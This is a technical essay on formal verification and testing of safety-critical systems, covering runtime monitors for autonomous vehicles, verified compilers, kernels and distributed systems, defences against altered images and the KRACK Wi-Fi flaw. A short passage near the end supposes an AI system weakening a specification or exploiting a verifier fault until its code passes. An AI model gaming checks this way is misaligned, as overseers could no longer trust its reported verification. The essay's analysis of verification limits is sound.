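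Each premise has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the premise is currently true. For example, a monitor for the vehicle's motion can compare the vehicle's responses to commands with the model's predictions, and a strong current will make the two differ. The monitors should be *calibrated*, meaning that when a monitor gives a probability of 90 per cent, the premise is true about 90 per cent of the time.

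The vehicle then combines the separate probabilities. It cannot just multiply them, because murky water, for example, can hide a real obstacle, create a false one and spoil the distance estimates all at once. Adams's bound applies even when errors are related in this way. Suppose the vehicle has detected no obstacle, murky water has reduced confidence in the pipeline estimates to 80 per cent, and the other three relevant premises each have a probability of 99 per cent. The uncertainties add up to 23 per cent, so the probability that all four premises are true is at least 77 per cent. An operator can see that most of the uncertainty comes from the pipeline sonar and bring the vehicle closer or end the mission.

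A false premise does not always lead to an accident, so Ruchkin and colleagues treat the combined probability as a lower limit on the chance that the mission is safe. They hope to make this limit less pessimistic by measuring how the premises depend on one another. Their paper is a plan with no measurements, so it does not show how well the monitors would work at sea.

A more recent paper, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), considers vehicles and robots that use very large general-purpose networks, such as those that interpret both images and language. It recommends that each sensing component come with a written contract stating, for example, the sensor quality and surroundings it needs. When these conditions fail, or the component's uncertainty is too high, it should report "unknown" or a reduced level of service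 instead of passing on a doubtful answer. This too is a research agenda, and it leaves open how a component can detect that its surroundings are unfamiliar.

### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor can check a premise directly only if it has access to everything the premise mentions, and the braking car can't access the true distance. Mitra and colleagues describe this as a general limit on using perception contracts in operation. Astorga and colleagues propose checking contracts in special places where other sensors can establish a vehicle's true position, which is a form of testing before release.

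The TaxiNet monitor works without the aircraft's true position and does not depend on the camera's accuracy, but this makes it more dependent on the premise that the model of the aircraft's motion is correct. If a gust pushed the aircraft from the centre strip into the right-hand one, the monitor would still place it in the centre strip and could accept an output that sends the aircraft off the taxiway.

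The monitors for the underwater vehicle give probabilities, which are only as reliable as the data the engineers used to calibrate them. In unfamiliar water, a network may produce a wrong output with high confidence, and its monitor may then report high confidence too. If the sonar network misses an obstacle, its output may look normal. A monitor also cannot check a premise that nobody has listed.

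An independent sensor can help, but its readings also need interpretation. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a monitor for a driverless car should be simple enough to verify, brake only with good reason, and prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They conclude that a conventional monitor, with its own view of the road, cannot do all three. For example, snowflakes reflect lidar rays, so a monitor that brakes when 10 per cent of the rays return from nearby may stop for snow on an empty road, but one that waits for 90 per cent may hit a motorcycle. A program that can distinguish snow from motorcycles would avoid both errors, but would probably be too complicated to verify.

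### Whether it helps to isolate the camera

A critic could accept these findings but object that the proofs have isolated the hardest premise without making it easier to support. Engineers already suspected that the camera was the weak point, and after the proof they still have only a sample of pictures, often from a simulator. Mitra and colleagues concede that a guarantee based on a fixed set of pictures holds only in a narrow range of conditions, and that pictures with known true positions are easy to produce in a simulator but expensive to collect in the real world. They also cite work on a simulated racing car with noisy lidar. The researchers used conformal prediction to bound the sensing error and could guarantee only 75 per cent safety.

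A contract does not enlarge the sample either. Even if no estimate in the 800 test drives had violated its contract, the 3/n rule would only put an upper limit of about 1 drive in 270 on the rate of violations. A tester without a contract who saw no lane departures in 800 drives could claim the same limit for the rate of departures.

The objection is right about the quantity of evidence, but a contract also affects which evidence engineers collect and what they can learn from it. It gives a network's developers a numerical target that varies with the situation. A tester could approximate this target by adding artificial errors to a simulated car's estimates and noting when it crashes, but would try only some of the combinations. The taxiing assumption covers every sequence of outputs in its model. It does not depend on which network the aircraft uses, so it still applies if developers retrain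 TaxiNet, although they have to test the new network against it.

Engineers can also use such a target to direct their tests. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that replaces the camera network with a simple stand-in and calculates when a perception error would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. A program then searches only those situations for pictures that the real network gets wrong. Researchers have used this method to find failures in simulated driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. Random driving might take a very long time to produce the same situations. A failure found this way is a counterexample in the simulator, whether or not anyone can prove that the network is accurate.

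These benefits are greatest while engineers are still looking for faults. They are much smaller when engineers need to estimate how often the finished vehicle will fail, because that estimate is limited by how well the sample supports the camera premise.

Once a proof has shown how much depends on the camera, designers can also change the vehicle so that its safety depends on a different premise. Jackson and colleagues do this by leaving perception to the main driving system and having the monitor check its evidence. The main system must supply a *certificate*, a selection of lidar readings that show the road ahead is clear, before the car drives on. It can use neural networks to choose the readings, for instance to leave out those from snowflakes, but it cannot alter them, because the sensor signs each one electronically. The monitor checks that the readings cover the path densely enough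 to rule out any obstacle above a certain size. This check is simple enough to verify formally, even though finding suitable readings may be difficult.

The proof then doesn't need a premise about the accuracy of a neural network. If a network chooses badly, the monitor rejects the certificate and the car brakes unnecessarily. The proof still relies on the lidar. A ray that never returns doesn't count as evidence of a clear road, so the fault that affected the racing car would not by itself produce a valid certificate. But a ray that bounces off a shiny surface onto something further away could give a false distance, and engineers would have to test how often that happens.

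## Comparisons and field records: where faults in verified software were found

The racing car crashed because of its lidar, which the proof had assumed to be accurate. Verified software is better evidence of whether faults usually lie outside the proved part, because researchers have searched finished programs for faults, sometimes for years. In a few cases they also applied both proof and testing to the same system, or ran the same tests on proved and unproved programs.

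### Random tests of C compilers

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into wrong instructions for the processor without any warning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing 11 compilers for the programming language C. One of them, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. The other ten, including the widely used GCC and LLVM, have no such proof. The method has four steps:

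1. A generator called Csmith writes a random C program that has only one correct result.
2. Several compilers translate it.
3. The researchers run the translations and compare the results.
4. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which.

A vote among compilers would be misleading if several of them shared a fault. Shared faults were common among the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

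"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some programs and silently mistranslated others. Six of CompCert's faults were in its unverified front end, the stage that first interprets the C text. One of them made a program treat −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more faults came from the model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced invalid instructions, but the next program in the chain rejected them.

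The middle stages of a compiler rearrange a program to make it faster. Csmith's designers aimed it at these stages, and it found 49 of its 79 GCC faults and 75 of its 202 LLVM faults there, but none in CompCert's verified middle stages. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation.

The same project produced both the front end and the middle stages, and the faults were in the front end, which was unproved. The proof therefore probably explains this record better than careful programming does. The main developer responded partly by extending the proof to some of the front end.

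Testing served LLVM well too. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM 2.4 mistranslated 7.5 per cent and LLVM 2.8 only about 2 in a million. On these programs alone, there is little difference between LLVM 2.8 and CompCert. However, LLVM's developers had been repairing the faults that Csmith exposed, and at the time Csmith generated no programs with recursion, in which a function calls itself. The low rate is therefore no evidence about recursive programs, which CompCert's theorem covers.

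### Proof and testing on one naval system

SHOLIS is a computer system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are outside the safe limits for helicopter takeoff or landing. Engineers at the British firm Praxis used both proof and testing on its software and recorded which activity found each fault. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes the results.

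The engineers wrote the specification in a mathematical notation called Z and carried out about 150 proofs about it. Most of these checked that an operation has a possible result in every situation where the crew may use it. The engineers then proved that the safety-critical code met the specification, and that no part of the program could fail through an error such as division by zero. An earlier account, by King et al. (1999), in *The Value of Verification*, gives each activity's share of the faults found and of the project's 19 person-years:

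| Activity | Share of faults | Share of effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Tests of how the parts fit together | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Tests of separate parts | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Proofs about the specification took about six person-months and found as many faults as the unit tests, which took nearly five person-years. These fault counts include trivial errors. Proofs about the specification were again the most efficient in the 2000 account, which counts only the 330 faults that could have affected the delivered system.

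The order of the work affects such figures, because the method used first finds the easy faults. The specification proofs were done before any testing, while most of the code proofs were done after it. The engineers checked a sample of the faults found by unit tests and concluded that code proof would have caught them too, except for some in numerical calculations.

One comparison avoids this difficulty. Some engineers were proving properties of the specification while an independent team studied the same document to write system tests, which ran to about 300 pages. Both teams had already reviewed the specification. With similar effort, the engineers doing the proofs found 50 faults in it and the test writers found four.

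The proofs exposed requirements that contradicted each other and combinations of inputs that the specification did not cover. In at least ten cases, though, the proof would have succeeded despite the fault. The engineer noticed, while working out exactly what the specification meant, that it required the wrong behaviour or did not define what should happen to some variable. King and colleagues credit the proofs for these ten as well, because the engineers had to understand the specification more deeply than its other readers did, though a sceptic could credit close reading.

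Testing also found faults that proof could not. The proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding, which caused problems in two short but critical calculations. Tests of the whole system often exposed mistakes in the requirements or in how the engineers expressed them in Z.

King and colleagues did not compare how serious the faults were, and they warn that one project with 330 faults is too small to be conclusive. Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, adds that the project is old and that formal methods have improved since. The comparison also measures the cost of finding faults, not how often the finished system will fail.

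### Defences against altered pictures

A small, deliberate change to a picture can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences. They supported some only by showing that trial attacks failed, and others by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them made it hard to calculate, using existing attacks, which way to alter a picture, but harmful alterations were still possible. Attacks adapted to these seven defeated six completely and one partly.

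The earlier trials misled people because they were not a fair sample of later use, which the 3/n bound requires. An attacker chooses the input, and can do so after studying the defence. A network may therefore resist every attack in a large collection and still fail against the next one.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a bound for a defence that works by voting. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and asks the network to label them all. The most common label wins. Let σ be the strength of the noise, and suppose that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

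R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then R is 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. If all 100,000 receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives an R of about 1.9. The sample size limits the guarantee, as expected from the reduction claim. But the guarantee covers every altered picture within distance R, including those no attacker has devised yet. Without the theorem, the same 100,000 results would show only how the network responds to random noise.

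The bound is small in practice. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could prove that the label would stay correct for 49 per cent of test pictures under changes of size up to 0.5. A change of that size is enough to shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The theorem does not cover larger changes, even those a person would hardly notice.

### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

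A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several servers, so that the service survives if one fails. The servers follow a *protocol*, a set of rules for agreeing on the data, which is notoriously hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, tested it and checked whether known faults in other systems also occurred in these, and found 16 faults.

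| Cause | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The interface with the network, the disk or the computer's memory | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | A check in a client program could never fail, so it checked nothing |
| The verification tools | 3 | A user who interrupted the verifier saw a report that the program had passed |

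Chapar shows how a false premise caused several of the interface faults. Its algorithm needs a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its programmers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and a lost one could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update.

One fault was in code that Verdi's developers had generated from a verified program. If a server had missed more than half a million requests, another server bringing it up to date ran out of a kind of working memory and crashed. The proof showed that the calculation would give the right answer, but not how much memory it would need. Verified code can therefore fail because of a property that nobody proved.

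Whether the other specification fault counts as a fault depends partly on a definition. Fonseca and colleagues changed a few lines of IronFleet so that it could carry out the same request twice, and the verifier still accepted it. IronFleet's developers replied that, as they understood it, the standard they had proved allowed this, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Anyone who expected each request to take effect exactly once would still have relied on something the proof did not establish.

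The worst tool fault made IronFleet's verification worthless while it lasted. A script that managed the verification misinterpreted the underlying prover's crash message and reported success. The developers had also packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. Together, these mistakes meant the tools could accept any program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. The parts of the verifier that reason about proofs did not cause the fault.

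Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the protocols themselves. They also sampled a year of reports about four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 faults were in the protocols. They suggest that a verified part fails only if the programmer makes a mistake that a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide.

The same sample also limits what one can claim for verification. Of the 555 faults in the four larger systems, 12 (about 2 per cent) were protocol faults, so a proof that eliminated all of them would have left 543. Another 70 per cent were in data storage and management tools. The three verified systems were research prototypes that lacked most of those features, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total fault counts.

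The verified systems also had serious faults. Nine of the 11 interface faults could make servers crash or stop responding, although these systems are meant to keep a service running. But the unverified interfaces typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, so people knew where to look for faults. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a set of tests for the interfaces, specifications and tools that detects 13 of the 16 faults without testing the verified parts.

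### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the memory and processor time that every other program uses. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a proof that the 8,700 lines of C in a small kernel meet their specification. Testing and early use had exposed 16 faults in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

Klein and colleagues stated that the seL4 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, and about 600 lines of assembly code. Yang and colleagues used seL4 as an example of why compiler faults matter, since a mistranslation could undermine the proof. Researchers have since removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the compiled instructions match the C code.

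The hardware premise has proved false in at least one respect. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the kernel. Even a correct kernel can't keep that memory secret if the processor doesn't enforce the separation. The fix was to change how the kernel arranged its memory on the affected machines.

The seL4 developers still run a test suite on real circuit boards. The proofs cover only certain processors and configurations, so tests are the main evidence for the rest. Even on a verified configuration, the tests exercise the start-up code and the hardware, and a clean run supports premises that the proof needs. Because of the proof, the developers don't need to test every path through the C code.

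### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the phone and the access point exchange four messages, known as the *four-way handshake*, to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker within radio range could nevertheless read much of what a phone sent.

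The weakness was in a step that the proof had left out. The phone installs the key after the third message. If the access point receives no reply, it sends that message again, and the phone installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat while the key is in use. Once they repeat, an attacker can compare messages and recover their contents. A weak signal could trigger the same reset with no attacker present.

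Both properties that He and colleagues proved still hold. The attack doesn't reveal the key or let anyone impersonate the phone during the handshake. Cryptographers had also proved the encryption method secure on the premise that its counter never repeats, but nobody had proved that the handshake kept the counter from repeating.

The standard made the omission easy to overlook. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, complained in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that it contained no formal description of a device's states, only scattered pseudocode. Programmers who followed the pseudocode introduced the weakness. The consequences were worse on some Android phones, where a repeated message made the phone install an all-zero key.

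Testing had not exposed the problem either. Devices worldwide had used the handshake for more than a decade, a far longer record than any tester could produce. But ordinary users would not notice a repeated counter, so this record was no evidence that the counter never repeats. Vanhoef found the weakness while rereading some code, when he wondered what would happen if a device called the key-installation function twice.

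The first repairs were incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, found further ways to make devices reinstall keys, and concluded that formal models of the standard would help. Singh, Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties*, used such models to check whether each known attack broke a required property or showed that the list of properties was incomplete. Other researchers spent about 12 person-months on a model that includes key installation and the repeated counter, with enough detail to reveal the original attacks. They used it to prove that the repaired protocol resists a large class of attacks on its keys.

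### Verified designs and AI-written code

Many developers verify a design and then write the program by hand. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, and programmers have implemented it many times without proofs about their code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports faults in such programs. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the result, but it says that programs written without a formal specification would have had many more faults. It adds that the specification covers only the core of the protocol, and that the code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, human or language model.

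An AI system can write both a program and its proof. A sound proof checker gives the same result whoever wrote the proof, so authorship need not matter for the steps it checks, but it may matter for the specification and the tools. A system that revises its work until the verifier reports success might come across a fault like the one in IronFleet's script, or weaken the specification until the program passes. Fonseca and colleagues note that correct verification tools are even more important if the programmer is an adversary.

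### What aviation guidelines accept

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the guidelines for airliner software, explains when formal analysis, including proof, counts as evidence. Manufacturers may use such analysis instead of many manual reviews and some tests, chiefly those that check small units of code against their detailed requirements.

Under the guidelines' conditions, the manufacturer must justify every assumption behind the analysis and show that the method is sound. If the proof concerns the source code, the manufacturer must also show that the compiler preserves the proved property, or test the compiled program. CompCert's front-end faults show why this is needed.

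Testers of airliner software normally measure which parts of the program their tests execute. Code that no test reaches may be useless, or may do something that isn't in the requirements. A proof doesn't execute the program, so DO-333 instead requires engineers to check that the requirements are complete and that the analysis fully covers each one, and to look for unused code and unintended connections between data.

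Some tests on the flight computer remain compulsory. They check that the software works with the actual hardware, and typical targets include slow responses, mishandled signals from devices and exhausted memory, which was the fault behind Verdi's crash. King and colleagues also expected engineers to keep testing compilers, hardware and timing for the foreseeable future.

### How far the software record applies to cameras

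The record supports the reply that proofs show where evidence is needed. In CompCert and the distributed systems, researchers searched both the proved and the unproved parts, and almost all the faults they found were in the unproved parts or concerned properties nobody had proved. But the record covers a few small systems built by experts, and a search can miss faults. Researchers who concentrate on source code, as Fonseca and colleagues did, may overlook faults in the hardware or operating system.

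The braking car's controller is software of this kind. It applies a short rule to a distance estimate, and engineers could verify its code as thoroughly as a kernel. Proofs about its specification could be as useful as they were for SHOLIS, since contradictions and missing cases arise before anyone chooses a camera. But the camera may be the largest risk. If its errors cause 90% of collisions, a perfect proof about everything else can prevent at most the other 10%.

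The premise about the camera is also harder to test than the premises behind the verified servers, though it is just as precise. A tester can deliberately break "The network delivers each message once" by repeating a message, then see whether the server copes. To break "Every estimate is within 3 m", a tester has to find the lighting, weather and objects that mislead the neural network, and the cause of the error is not confined to a few hundred lines of code.

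Repairs differ as well. When Csmith exposed faults in CompCert's front end, the compiler's developer could correct them and extend the proof to cover more of the front end. If engineers find that a camera's neural network makes errors in low sun, they can retrain it, but retraining also changes its behaviour on other pictures, and they need a new sample to find out how.

A proof can't cover the whole camera, but it can sometimes cover part of it. The voting defence uses a theorem and a measured probability in place of the premise that a network resists small changes to a picture. A driver's camera must also cope with fog and glare, which change a picture far more than the theorem allows.
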